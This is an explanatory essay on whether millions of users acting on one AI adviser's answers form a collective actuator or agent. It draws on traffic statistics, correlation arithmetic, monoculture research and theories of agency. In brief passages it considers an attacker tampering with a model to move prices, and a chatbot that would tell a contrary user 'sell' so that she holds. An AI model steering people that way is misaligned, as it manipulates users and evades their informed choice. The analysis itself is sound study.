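# When many people separately follow one AI system's advice: collective influence, agency and measurement

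## One adviser and many users: what the question is

On the same morning, a saver, a voter and a patient each ask ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, a question. The saver asks whether to sell a share fund that has been falling for a week. The voter asks which of two council candidates is closer to her views on housing. The patient asks whether to call the doctor about a headache that began with a new blood-pressure tablet. The model only writes the answers, and each user finds theirs sensible and acts on it. The three users have never met and want different things.

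Suppose that a million savers ask about falling funds in the same week, and that the answers lean towards holding on. Fewer people sell than otherwise would have, and prices fall a little less. Each saver made a decision about her own money, but the model's advice affected the market through their combined decisions. Are the savers then instruments of one system? Do the model and the savers together form a kind of agent spread over a million households? And does this differ fundamentally from the simpler case of one person who does whatever an AI recommends? A forum post, *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?*, describes the change behind these questions, which is that a handful of models now does work that many different consultants used to share.

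### Advisers, actuators and loops

An adviser model is an AI model that answers questions or recommends actions but leaves the acting to people. An actuator is the part of a control system that turns the system's outputs into changes in the world. In a household thermostat system, a sensor reads the room's temperature and a controller compares the reading with the setting. If the room is too cold, the controller switches on the boiler, which is the actuator. The boiler's heat changes the sensor's next reading, which determines whether the boiler stays on. Engineers call this a closed loop, because the results of the system's outputs change its later outputs. If a timer instead switched the boiler on at six every morning, regardless of the temperature, the system would run in open loop.

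A person can take the boiler's place in a feedback loop. For example, a market gardener might ask an AI model how much to water her tomatoes, water them accordingly, measure the soil moisture the next day, report the reading and ask again. This is an operator loop, in which one person or organisation asks an AI, carries out the answer, reports the result and asks again. The gardener supplies both the sensor and the actuator. The model cannot turn on a tap, but as long as she does what it recommends, the watering follows its outputs much as the boiler follows the thermostat. If she stops reporting the readings, the loop is open.

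A collective actuator would be a population whose members, by separately acting on one adviser's outputs, jointly turn them into a large-scale effect. It is less obvious here whether that effect feeds back to the adviser, since most savers will never tell the chatbot how things went. But the loop can also close through web search. In Kantrowitz's interview *OpenAI*, Adam Fry, who leads the company's consumer product, said that ChatGPT searches the web when people ask about finance or health. If Monday's advice held up the price of a fund, a search on Tuesday would return the higher price, and Tuesday's answers could shift with it, even if nobody had designed that feedback.

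Writers on AI safety have long used the word "oracle" for something close to an adviser model. In *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, the blogger Steve defined an oracle as an AI that only answers questions, and contrasted it with an agent, which might also send emails or control actuators. Steve liked oracles partly because they allow a simple rule that outsiders might be able to check, which is that the most capable systems may only put pixels on a screen. Steve has since added a note that the post contains errors and no longer reflects his thinking. A commenter replied that having humans technically in the loop may not make much difference in practice. If that is right, restricting an AI to a screen limits its direct actions but does rather little to limit what it causes through the people who use it.

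ChatGPT can now also act for its users. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced agents called dots. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), dots spot changes in a user's email or calendar without a prompt, browse websites, sign in to accounts with permission and pay for purchases once the user confirms. They come with paid plans, which a little over 100 million people have, or roughly one for every twelve weekly users. The same product can therefore be only an adviser in one conversation, as when a saver asks about her fund, and also act for the user in the next, as when she instructs an agent to sell it.

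### How many people ask, and how many ask for advice

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on September 29, gives the company's "collective" audience as 1.2 billion weekly users. Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the same conference that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, so "collective" appears to refer to ChatGPT alone. The figure is OpenAI's own. It counts people rather than questions, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* points out, so someone who wants a pancake recipe counts the same as someone deciding whether to remortgage a house.

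The share of all chatbot use that this makes up depends heavily on what one counts. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) gives shares of browser visits, estimated by the analytics firm Similarweb. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) reports figures from the marketing agency Graphite, which added mobile app sessions to Similarweb's data. Digital Applied (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower, which tries to count each user once across all channels. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) counts referrals, the visits that chatbots send to other websites.

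| Measure | Period (2026) | ChatGPT | Gemini (Google) | Claude (Anthropic) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser visits | September | 56.4% | 25.0% | 9.6% | Infobae |
| Browser visits and mobile app sessions | July–September | 81.4% | 5% | 6.8% | *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* |
| Unique users | May | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | Digital Applied |
| Referrals to websites | April | 76.85% | 9% | 2.66% | Statcounter |

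Estimates of ChatGPT's share range from under half to over four fifths, but they may all be correct because they measure different things. Similarweb estimates that ChatGPT had 5.9 billion browser visits in September, while Graphite's figure, which includes apps, is 61.35 billion, so browser visits seem to cover about a tenth of the use. Someone who opens the app ten times a day adds ten sessions but only one user. Browser counts also leave out answers that reach people through a company's other products or through software built on its models. This is a serious omission for Gemini, which Google has put into its search engine, phones and office programs. Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* notes that Graphite leaves out desktop apps because it lacks reliable data, and that Graphite and Similarweb both sell services in this market.

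Referrals are the measure most likely to mislead here. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, a simulation study of AI wealth management, Kohli (2026) takes a Statcounter figure of 80.5 percent for September 2026 as one provider's share of worldwide chatbot "usage". But Statcounter's data leave out a saver who reads an answer, closes the app and leaves her money where it is, because she has not clicked on a link. Her behaviour is what we need to measure.

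By every measure, one company serves between nearly half and four fifths of the market, and three companies together serve more than four fifths. ChatGPT's share of browser visits fell from 71.8 percent in October 2025 to 56.4 percent in September 2026 because its rivals grew faster, although its own visits rose over the course of 2026. Traffic shows how many people could have acted on an answer, but none of these figures measures uptake, the extent to which advice changes what people do compared with what they would have done without it.

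Not all of this traffic is advice. The best breakdown comes from a study that OpenAI did with a Harvard economist when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. As *What ChatGPT Users Want* summarises it, 28.3 percent of conversations sought guidance, 28.1 percent concerned writing and 21.3 percent sought information. *AI Now Commands 56% Of Search Volume Worldwide, Study Finds* (2026) puts "asking" at 52 percent of prompts, with the rest going to tasks and self-expression, but that broader category includes plain questions of fact. Multiplying 28.3 percent by 1.2 billion users would not give the number of people who seek advice each week, because the percentage describes conversations and many people have several kinds. The breakdown is also old. Fry told Kantrowitz that over the past year people who once came for writing and coding help have moved into finance and health questions, so the share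 seeking advice may well have gone up.

Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors, in which 62 percent said they used AI tools for investment decisions but only 22 percent said they used them to assist portfolio decisions. These are self-reports, and the gap suggests that much of the reported use did not involve choosing what to buy or sell. The United States also accounts for only 8.8 percent of assistant traffic in Graphite's count, so the survey covers a small part of the user population.

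### Three ways of coming to act alike

Forty drivers leave a motorway at the same exit within ten minutes. They may have agreed on it by phone, each may have followed the car in front, or each may have heard the same traffic report. Someone watching from a bridge could not tell these cases apart. But agreement and imitation both need a connection between the drivers, so the convoy would break up if they could not phone or see one another. If they were all listening to the same report, they would still take the same exit.

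When many people separately consult one adviser, the only mechanism at issue is the common source. The saver doesn't know that other savers have asked, and she would have received much the same answer if they hadn't. Real cases mix the mechanisms. She may tell her brother what she did, and he may copy her without opening the app, which spreads the adviser's influence further by imitation.

A common source can also be something other than an adviser. All the savers saw the same prices fall, and many would have reacted the same way without a chatbot. Kohli's simulation treats shared market data, shared AI models and automated selling rules as three separate channels. It builds the view behind each client's portfolio from a part common to all models, a part specific to one provider and a part that comes from the client's own circumstances. Kohli sets the client's part at 40 percent of the variation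 and treats about half of the remainder as common to every provider. These are settings in a model of agents that trade on their clients' behalf, which goes beyond advice. They still show that users of the same chatbot can get rather different answers, and that users of rival chatbots may share a source if the rival models are similar enough.

### Three questions and four positions

Someone who asks whether "ChatGPT moved the market" is usually asking several questions at once: whether there is a large aggregate effect, whether that effect is directed at anything, and, if so, who or what directs it.

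Whether advice has a large collective effect and whether anyone aimed at that effect are separate questions. A traffic report can empty a motorway and jam the next village without anyone intending it. A developer might try to raise turnout among young voters and fail because they ignore the chatbot on politics. Even when there is both an aim and an effect, the aim could belong to any of several parties. Kohli considers what happens when a model provider is compromised. If an attacker had tampered with the model that the savers consult, a push on prices would serve the attacker's purpose, and the developer and the savers would have had no part in choosing it. Even strong evidence that millions of users moved together therefore doesn't show that anything steered them.

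There are four main positions on what the many users and their adviser amount to:

1. The users work as one actuator, because their separate decisions depend on a single source and so turn its outputs into effects much as a boiler does for a thermostat.
2. Correlated behaviour is not agency, because people can respond alike to a common cause, with enormous results, and still form nothing that has aims of its own.
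3. The agency lies in the developer and its feedback loops, because the company that trains the model, observes how people respond and adjusts it is the one doing the steering.
4. The users remain separate deciders, because each of them weighs, adapts or ignores the advice for reasons of her own.

More than one of these four options can be true. Users could work as an actuator without anything in the arrangement amounting to a new agent, or the actuator could be real and belong to the developer. The sharpest conflict is between the claim that users work as one actuator and the claim that they remain separate deciders. Much of that conflict is factual. For example, users do not work as an actuator if uptake is close to zero.

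## The case that the users work as one actuator

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that stay fixed once training ends. Everyone who consults a given model gets answers from the same weights, so the saver with the falling fund and a stranger with a similar fund are consulting the same rule for turning questions into answers. AI researchers call this rule a policy. The same policy may give the two people different replies, because they word their questions differently, the chatbot may draw on earlier conversations, and the model's word choice is partly random.

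If this policy leans towards holding on, each saver who keeps her fund because of it carries out a small part of the policy. One saver's decision not to sell has a trivial effect, but a million such decisions could hold up a price.

Users can work together as a reliable actuator even if each of them often ignores the chatbot's advice, as long as there are enough of them. Suppose that the advice changes what a saver does one time in ten, and that a million savers decide independently. Nobody could predict what any one of them will do, but the number who change course will be 100,000, give or take about 300. A controller would therefore get about a tenth of the full effect almost every time, even though a single operator who carried out one instruction in ten would be nearly useless to it.

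Some people who debate oracles on AI safety forums similarly argue that an oracle whose answers people follow puts optimisation pressure on the world, meaning a consistent push towards some outcomes and away from others. The most extreme version of this argument is that an oracle is as much an agent as any other system unless nobody acts on its answers. In a milder version, the push is consistent because people tend to use answers in the obvious way. For example, someone who asks what code to put into a robot will usually put that code into the robot. If the link between answers and actions were haphazard, the pushes would point in all directions and mostly cancel.

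The actuator position needs only the milder version. A boiler turns a thermostat's signals into heat whether or not the thermostat counts as an agent, and the users count as an actuator if they turn the AI system's answers into effects about as regularly.

### What Anthropic tells its own model

*Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its chatbot Claude to behave, says that because so many people with different aims write to Claude, its decisions about how to respond are "more like *policies* than individual choices". It recommends imagining that 1,000 different people have sent the same message, such as a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. A few of the senders may mean harm, but most are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Claude can tell all of them what not to mix. If a request is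 dangerous enough, Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to hurt others.

Anthropic makes this point about people who might misuse an answer. Savers who hold on to a fund aren't misusing anything, but the reasoning still applies, because deciding how Claude should answer one saver also decides how it should answer everyone who sends much the same message.

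Anthropic addresses combined influence more directly in its guidance on honesty. Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views "could have an outsized effect on society" compared with one person doing the same. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to favour answers that help people weigh evidence for themselves, and to avoid results such as people's views becoming more alike. On political questions, it wants Claude to give balanced information by default and to keep unsolicited opinions to itself.

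Anthropic also gives scale as one reason Claude should rarely take drastic steps on its own initiative, for example when it comes across signs of fraud during a task. The company writes that errors "can compound or be duplicated across conversations". Unlike one accountant's misreading of a set of books, a model's tendency to misread such books will produce the same mistake wherever similar books turn up.

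These passages give a developer's reasons for a design and don't measure how much Claude has influenced anyone, but they are relevant to whether its users' advice has a common source. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the document, Anthropic says that the text directly shapes Claude's behaviour, though the outputs might not always live up to it. Anthropic also says that it uses the text at various stages of training and that Claude draws on it to write training data. A change to one document can therefore alter the answers that a very large number of people receive.

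In another passage of the constitution, Anthropic observes that people who tried to seize power illegitimately have historically needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and any of them could refuse. Anthropic worries that AI could remove this check by doing the work instead, and it wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that can refuse. When an AI only advises, people still do the work, so the check might appear to be intact, which would count against the actuator position. But a soldier ordered to fire on protesters can see what the order is for, while a saver who follows advice to keep her fund sees only her own account. She is free to reject the advice, but she can hardly refuse to take part in a market-wide effect that she has no way of noticing.

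### A shared tilt

A common adviser can change a crowd's behaviour in two ways. It can push people in the same direction every time (a shared tilt), or it can make them move together in a direction that varies from case to case (correlated fluctuation). Either can produce a large total from small individual effects, but the effects add up differently in each case.

If 1,000,000 voters each decide independently, as if by tossing a fair coin, a candidate can expect 500,000 votes. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from the average, is half the square root of the number of voters, or 500 votes. In about two out of three such elections, the candidate's total would be within 500 votes of 500,000.

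Now suppose that all the voters ask the same chatbot about the candidates, and that its answers raise each voter's chance of choosing candidate A from 50 to 51 percent. A gains 10,000 votes on average, twenty times the typical effect of chance. Only one voter in a hundred has switched, and those who did could probably give good reasons. The average gain is the same if only one voter in ten consults the chatbot but its answers raise those voters' chance of choosing A by ten points.

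A one-point tilt would be impossible to spot in a small group. Among 100 voters it moves the total by one vote, while chance moves it by five. At 2,500 voters, each moves it by 25. In larger groups the tilt has the greater effect, because it grows in proportion to the number of voters, while the effect of chance grows only with the square root of that number. The same tilt could therefore go unnoticed in a village's results and still decide a close national election.

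### Correlated fluctuation

Suppose 1,000,000 people each buy or sell one unit of a share every day and have no lasting preference for either. If they choose independently, purchases and sales nearly cancel, and the daily net total has a standard deviation of 1,000 units.

Suppose instead that the correlation between any two of them is 0.01, on a scale where 0 means their choices are unrelated and 1 means they always match. Two traders picked at random would then make the same choice only 50.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Yet the standard deviation of the net total rises to about 100,000 units, a hundred times what it was.

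A chatbot could produce this correlation if its answers leaned slightly towards buying on some days and towards selling on others, depending on the news. On a buying day, each user has a 55 percent chance of buying, so about 550,000 people buy, 450,000 sell, and the crowd buys a net 100,000 units. On a selling day, the numbers are reversed. If the two kinds of day are equally common, an auditor who averaged the advice over the year would find no bias.

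The tilt in the election moved the average result by 10,000 votes and left the scatter around it at about 500, whereas the correlation between the traders leaves the average at zero and widens the scatter. The remedies also differ. A developer who rebalanced the answers over the year would remove a tilt but not the daily swings. The distinction disappears in a one-off event, though, because a chatbot whose lean varied at random between elections would still favour one candidate in any given election, even if its lean averaged out over many of them.

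### Why more users do not smooth out the swings

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) shows why correlation prevents the swings from evening out as more people join. Swings do even out in insurance, where a company with a million customers can predict its claims better than one with a hundred. The paper studies language models that trade, and splits each model's action into two parts. The corrective part responds to the gap between the price and the true value. If a share is worth $120 and trades at $100, the corrective part is the buying due to the $20 gap. The non-corrective part is the rest, such as a response to recent trends or a news story.

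Suppose that N traders each have a non-corrective part with variance σ², which is the square of the standard deviation, and that the average correlation between pairs of traders is ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the individual variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair, where each covariance averages ρσ². There are N individuals and N(N − 1) ordered pairs. Turning the sum into an average means dividing its variance by N²:

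Variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The term (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks towards zero as N grows. The term ρσ², which Ross and colleagues call the floor, stays the same however many traders join. This floor remains because the number of pairs of traders grows almost as fast as N², which cancels the division by N², while the number of individual traders grows only as N.

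We can picture each trader's action as a private part plus a part that everyone shares. The private parts point in different directions and mostly cancel in a large enough crowd, but averaging leaves the shared part unchanged because it is the same for everyone. With ρ at 0.01, the two parts contribute equally to the variance of the average when there are 99 traders. With a million traders, the private parts contribute only about a ten-thousandth as much variance as the shared part.

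To estimate the floor for actual models, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios, averaged five answers from each model per scenario, and removed the part of each model's trades that tracked the price gap. The floor was 0.010 and the variance for a single model was 0.021, so nearly half of the remaining variance was common to the models. More capable models resembled one another more. After controlling for capability, two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies.

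This result supports the actuator position because it suggests that people who use rival chatbots may still be carrying out fairly similar policies. The evidence is thin, however. Seven models make only 21 pairs, and those pairs overlap. Averaging five answers also removes some of the randomness a real user would get, since users normally see one answer. And the models' answers may sometimes match for good reasons, for instance because the analysts' views in a scenario support a sensible conclusion.

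### How many independent deciders are left

The same arithmetic gives a crowd's effective number of independent deciders, which is the number of independent people whose average would vary as much as the crowd's does. For N people with average correlation ρ, it is N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ]. The million traders with a correlation of 0.01 have an effective number of 100, so their combined trades swing as much as those of 100 independent traders who each deal in blocks of 10,000 units.

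As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ. Kohli works out what ρ should be when clients use several AI providers, and arrives at this limit:

Effective number = 1 / [(1 − h)(ρx + (1 − ρx)H)]

- h is the share of the variation in views that comes from each client's own circumstances.
- ρx is the share of the remaining variation that all providers' models have in common.
- H is the Herfindahl index, a measure of market concentration that adds up the squares of the providers' market shares. It also equals the chance that two clients picked at random use the same provider.

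The formula follows from the correlation between the views of two clients picked at random. Their personal circumstances are unrelated, so they can share at most a fraction 1 − h of the variation in their views. Of that fraction, ρx is shared whichever providers they use. The rest, 1 − ρx, is shared only if they use the same provider, which has probability H. The correlation between their views is therefore (1 − h)(ρx + (1 − ρx)H), and the effective number is one divided by that.

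Kohli sets H at 0.66, using Statcounter's market shares, and takes ρx = 0.48 from the ratio of floor to variance that Ross and colleagues measured. With h at 0.4, the correlation is 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66), or about 0.49, and the effective number is 2.0. If the market split into very many small providers, H would fall to nearly 0, but the effective number would rise only to 3.5 because the models would still have so much in common. An effective number of 2.0 means that the average of the clients' views varies as much as the average of two independent people's views would, even though the clients can hold many different views.

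Some of these inputs affect the effective number far more than others. The choice of usage measure makes little difference. Replacing Statcounter's referral shares with Sensor Tower's estimate of unique users would lower H to about 0.3 and raise the effective number to about 2.6. A higher ρx also makes little difference. Kohli's stress case of 0.78, based on how closely two leading models agreed when they rated sentiment, gives an effective number of 1.8.

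The personal share h is another matter. Kohli assumed the value of 0.4 and cites no measurement for it, though other runs of the simulation use values from 0.2 to 0.9. Putting that range into the formula, with ρx at 0.48, gives these effective numbers:

| Personal share of views (h) | One provider (H = 1) | Kohli's baseline (H = 0.66) | Many small providers (H near 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
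| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 12 | 21 |

How personal the advice is thus mainly determines whether the crowd behaves like two people or like twenty. A chatbot that knew a saver's debts, age and plans might give her a very different answer from her neighbour's. If it largely ignored those details, h would be low.

The formula also covers only the part of people's views that isn't related to true values. If a fund is plainly overpriced and every adviser recommends selling it, the clients will all sell together, but their agreement doesn't affect the figure of 2.0. Kohli, an independent researcher, published the work as a preprint and used Claude to help develop the simulation and draft the text. A numerical check of the formula returned 1.98, which confirms the algebra but not the inputs. A low effective number also doesn't imply a crash, since more concentrated views did not increase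 market-wide selling in Kohli's market simulation.

These figures are for agents that trade automatically. Suppose instead that each user acts on the advice one time in ten and otherwise chooses independently. Two users then both follow the advice only one time in a hundred, so the correlation drops from 0.49 to about 0.005 and the effective number rises to roughly 200. The crowd is far more varied, but the net total of a million unit trades would still have a standard deviation of about 70,000 units, compared with 1,000 if the users were independent. The 70,000 figure is perhaps the most useful one for the case that the users work as one actuator, because it assumes that people ignore the chatbot nine times out of ten.

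### Leverage without a purpose

This arithmetic doesn't depend on the common source being an AI model. When it rains on a city, people buy umbrellas in every shop at once, and total sales swing far more than they would if customers bought independently. The formula for the floor also applies to these customers, although nobody concludes that the rain is using them to sell umbrellas.

Unlike rain, an adviser model gives answers that come from a policy, which a developer can change by retraining the model. Someone could therefore use the model to influence its users, but the size of its influence doesn't show whether anyone is doing so. If a chatbot's answers lean towards candidate A and bring A an extra 10,000 votes, the count would be the same whether the lean came from the text in its training data or from training that rewarded whatever won votes for A. In the first case, the votes are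 a by-product, and the answers would have been the same even if nobody had planned to vote. In the second, the answers lean towards A because that wins votes.

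## The case that correlated behaviour is not agency

A single blight can destroy a field of genetically identical potatoes because every plant has the same weakness, but the plants don't act together. On the view that correlated behaviour is not agency, a chatbot's users similarly form a monoculture, in which many decision makers rely on the same or closely similar models and so tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. Those mistakes have a common cause, but it doesn't follow that anything was aiming at the result.

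Someone who holds that correlated behaviour is not agency can accept all the arithmetic of the actuator position and still think that monoculture does serious harm. Much of the support for this view comes from the theory of monoculture, which explains large collective harms without assuming any collective aim.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Monoculture is most obviously dangerous during a shock, such as a recession in which a widely used credit-scoring model becomes inaccurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed that a shared algorithm can also do harm in normal times, even if it is more accurate than the method each user had before.

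In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or use an algorithm that gives every customer the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. Total welfare is the combined value of the two people they hire.

A small example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Two of the three candidates are equally strong and one is weak. The recruiters make their errors independently of each other, and the weak candidate's place in the rankings varies as follows:

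| Place of the weak candidate | Each recruiter | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 10% |
| Second | 40% | 44% |
| Last | 40% | 46% |

The algorithm is more accurate, since it ranks the weak candidate first less often and last more often. But if both firms use it, they hire the top two people on the same list, so the weak candidate gets a job 54 percent of the time.

If both firms use recruiters, the firm that hires first hires the weak candidate 20 percent of the time. In the other 80 percent it hires a strong one, and the second firm's recruiter then provides a fresh ranking. The second firm hires the weak candidate if that ranking puts him first (20 percent), or second behind the strong candidate already hired (half of 40 percent). Together these chances make 40 percent, and 40 percent of the remaining 80 is 32 percent. The weak candidate therefore gets a job 52 percent of the time,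 which is less often than with the better algorithm.

Each firm has a 27 percent chance of hiring the weak candidate when both use the algorithm, and a 26 percent chance when both use recruiters. A firm that went back to its recruiter alone would raise its risk to 28 percent. If its rival used a recruiter, the algorithm would cut the firm's risk from 26 to about 18 percent. So each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, but both end up slightly worse off than if they had both used recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can slow everyone's journey.

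Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if two conditions hold, then for recruiters of any accuracy there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt, leaving them jointly worse off. The first condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list is better on average than the second choice on that list. The second is that the firm that hires second does better on average when the firm before it had a less accurate ranking.

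The loss can be small. It is about 4 percent in one of their cases with three candidates. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets an average value of 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm has no effect, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm leaves both firms better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the welfare lost in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem a grave risk to overall welfare in that market, but it does not settle whether the same is true in other models of monoculture.

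The result also depends on rivalry, because the second firm does worse when the first has already hired the best person on their shared list. When two patients get the same sound advice about a headache, one following it doesn't leave the other worse off.

### The same person rejected everywhere

Total welfare can also hide who bears the errors. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied cases where every decision maker rejects the same person, which they call systemic failures. They measure the ratio of the share of people rejected everywhere to the share expected if the rejections were unrelated. For example, if three employers each reject 20 percent of applicants independently, 0.8 percent of applicants get three rejections. If all three still reject 20 percent but use the same screening program with the same criteria, 20 percent of applicants get three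 rejections, and the ratio is 25.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared ingredients raise this ratio by training sets of models on German credit records and US census data. The models in a set either all trained on the same records or each trained on a separate sample from the same source. Sharing records generally raised the ratio but barely changed the error rates, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have missed the difference. With the census data, the failures clustered on particular individuals much more than on racial groups.

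The results were mixed for models built on a shared foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks. In tests with photographs, these models failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch. All the tests used standard research datasets, and none followed people through real job applications. Bommasani and colleagues also point out that some applicants must fail everywhere if there are more candidates than jobs, so a systemic failure isn't always an injustice.

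In these hiring examples, the vendor may want only to rank candidates well and the firms only to hire good staff. Every firm can still reject the same applicant, even if no person or larger system aimed at that result. Whether an AI adviser and its users differ from these examples depends on what it takes to be an agent, and there are at least three well-developed accounts of that.

### Dennett's intentional stance

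Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) examines systems whose behaviour we can sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs to them. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance, which means treating a complex system as if it acted rationally on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. He contrasts it with the physical stance, which relies on the laws of physics, and the design stance, which relies on how something is supposed to work. Dennett counts anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" as an intentional system, in a line quoted in List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

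A chatbot passes this test for its replies. We can predict much of what it will write by supposing that it wants to answer the saver's question and knows roughly how funds work. But we don't need to suppose that it wants the fund's price to stay up.

Each saver passes too, since we predict her well by assuming that she wants to protect her money. But we predict the crowd of savers by predicting its members and adding up the results, and we learn nothing more by assuming that the crowd itself wants something.

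A passage from Dennett's essay *True Believers*, reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, suggests a sharper test for the savers and the chatbot taken together. Dennett compares a Martian, who charts the physical course of events, with an Earthling, who predicts from what people believe and want. The Earthling does well because patterns of belief and desire persist through physical disturbances. A woman who wants to be home for dinner will take the bus if her car won't start.

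The savers and the chatbot don't compensate for disturbances in this way. If half of the savers deleted the app, the effect on the price would roughly halve, and nothing would offset the loss. We would judge differently if the chatbot advised the remaining users more insistently whenever others left, so that the price stayed where it was. We could then predict the advice much better by supposing that something wanted the price at that level.

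Philosophers disagree about how much passing such a test proves. In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts the view that having a particular belief is an objective internal matter, like having a virus, with the view that it is more like having style or talent. List leans towards the first view. He treats predictability as good evidence of agency but thinks an agent must also have the right kind of internal states.

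### List and Pettit's conditions for a group agent

Christian List and Philip Pettit set out those states in their book *Group Agency*. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they regard three conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient for agency. An agent must represent how things are, have goals for how things should be, and be able to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals. List gives the example of believing there is tea in the kitchen, wanting some, and going to get it.

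According to List, firms, courts and states can meet these conditions, and we would struggle to explain what they do without treating them as agents. Pedestrians who happen to be on the same street don't meet the conditions. Workers on strike don't either, because the individual workers remain the agents even though they coordinate and bring about a joint effect. The savers have less in common than strikers do, since they have never agreed on anything.

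This doesn't settle the matter, though, because List's account allows for unusual kinds of agent. He accepts that the members of a group agent may disagree deeply about its aims. He also holds that agency can run on biological, electronic or social "hardware", and expects the boundaries between these to blur. A model and a million people could therefore form an agent in principle.

The model alone has something like representations of funds and prices, and it can act by writing answers or searching the web. List counts sophisticated AI systems as agents but considers some more limited ones advanced tools, and an adviser model might be either. If it has a goal, that goal is probably to answer the question well. Each saver clearly meets the conditions for agency, but the savers as a group have no process for forming a view of the market or a goal for it.

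The model could supply the representations and the users could supply the means of acting, but they lack a goal for the market as a whole that guides what the model writes. Suppose the savers formed an association, voted to keep the fund's price above $100, had the chatbot work out how much each member should hold, and agreed to trade accordingly. The association would have a goal, a view of the market and a way of acting, so it could well be a group agent, with the chatbot as part of its organisation. Yet its effect on the price might look the same as that of a million unconnected savers who had all received similar advice.

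### Would the advice change if people did the opposite?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental test for agency. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends only 75 percent of the time and slides the opposite way the other 25 percent. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it heads left. If the ice changes so that the mouse slides the wrong way 75 percent of the time, these odds reverse, and a mouse that can learn this from repeated trials will start heading left. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent, however well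 it stops the water, because it wouldn't change if the pipe got wider.

A thermostat fails for the same reason. If somebody converts the boiler into a cooler, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. Similarly, they say that when an AI system learns by trial and error, the training process is an agent, but the frozen policy it produces generally isn't.

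To apply this to the savers, suppose they start doing the opposite of what the chatbot tells them, selling when told to hold and holding when told to sell. Would the advice change?

If the weights stay fixed and nobody tells the chatbot about the effect of its advice, its policy won't change. Web search can change its answers without changing the policy. Suppose the policy is to recommend holding more firmly the further prices fall. The contrary savers read this advice and sell, which lowers the price. The next day, the chatbot's search returns the lower price, it urges people even more firmly to hold, and more of them sell. The chatbot is in a closed feedback loop, like the thermostat with the converted boiler. But its advice isn't aimed at keeping the price up, because it keeps urging people to hold after this advice has begun to lower the price.

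A saver might instead tell the chatbot that she always does the opposite of what it says. If it then replied "sell" so that she would hold, this would suggest an aim, which could be either to protect her savings or to support the fund. An experimenter could distinguish the two by keeping the consequences for her savings the same, varying only how the savers' combined decisions affect the price, and making sure the chatbot knew about the change. The advice would be aimed at the price only if it changed in response.

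Each saver counts as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' test, because she would start selling if she learned that selling protected her money better. But the crowd has no common policy that adapts in order to influence the price. If following the chatbot lost people money, many would stop using it. The savers and chatbot together would then behave differently, but only because each saver was protecting her own money. This conclusion could change if the developer retrained the model on what users did and rewarded a collective result.

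Another example from Kenton and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the view that the users and the adviser do not form an agent. In some AI systems, a "critic" estimates the reward that each possible action would bring, and an "actor" takes the action that the critic rates highest. Kenton and colleagues accept two descriptions of such a system. In the more detailed one, the actor and the critic are separate agents, because the actor's only goal is to follow the advice and the critic's only goal is to give accurate advice. In the other, which uses fewer variables, they are a single agent pursuing reward. Could a user who always obeys an adviser form a single agent with it in the same way?

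The comparison is imperfect because the critic adapts to how actions turn out, whereas the savers' chatbot has a frozen policy. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that their method wrongly treats a human and a robot with a shared goal as one agent. Even if the method identified the savers and their chatbot as one agent, that might be the same mistake.

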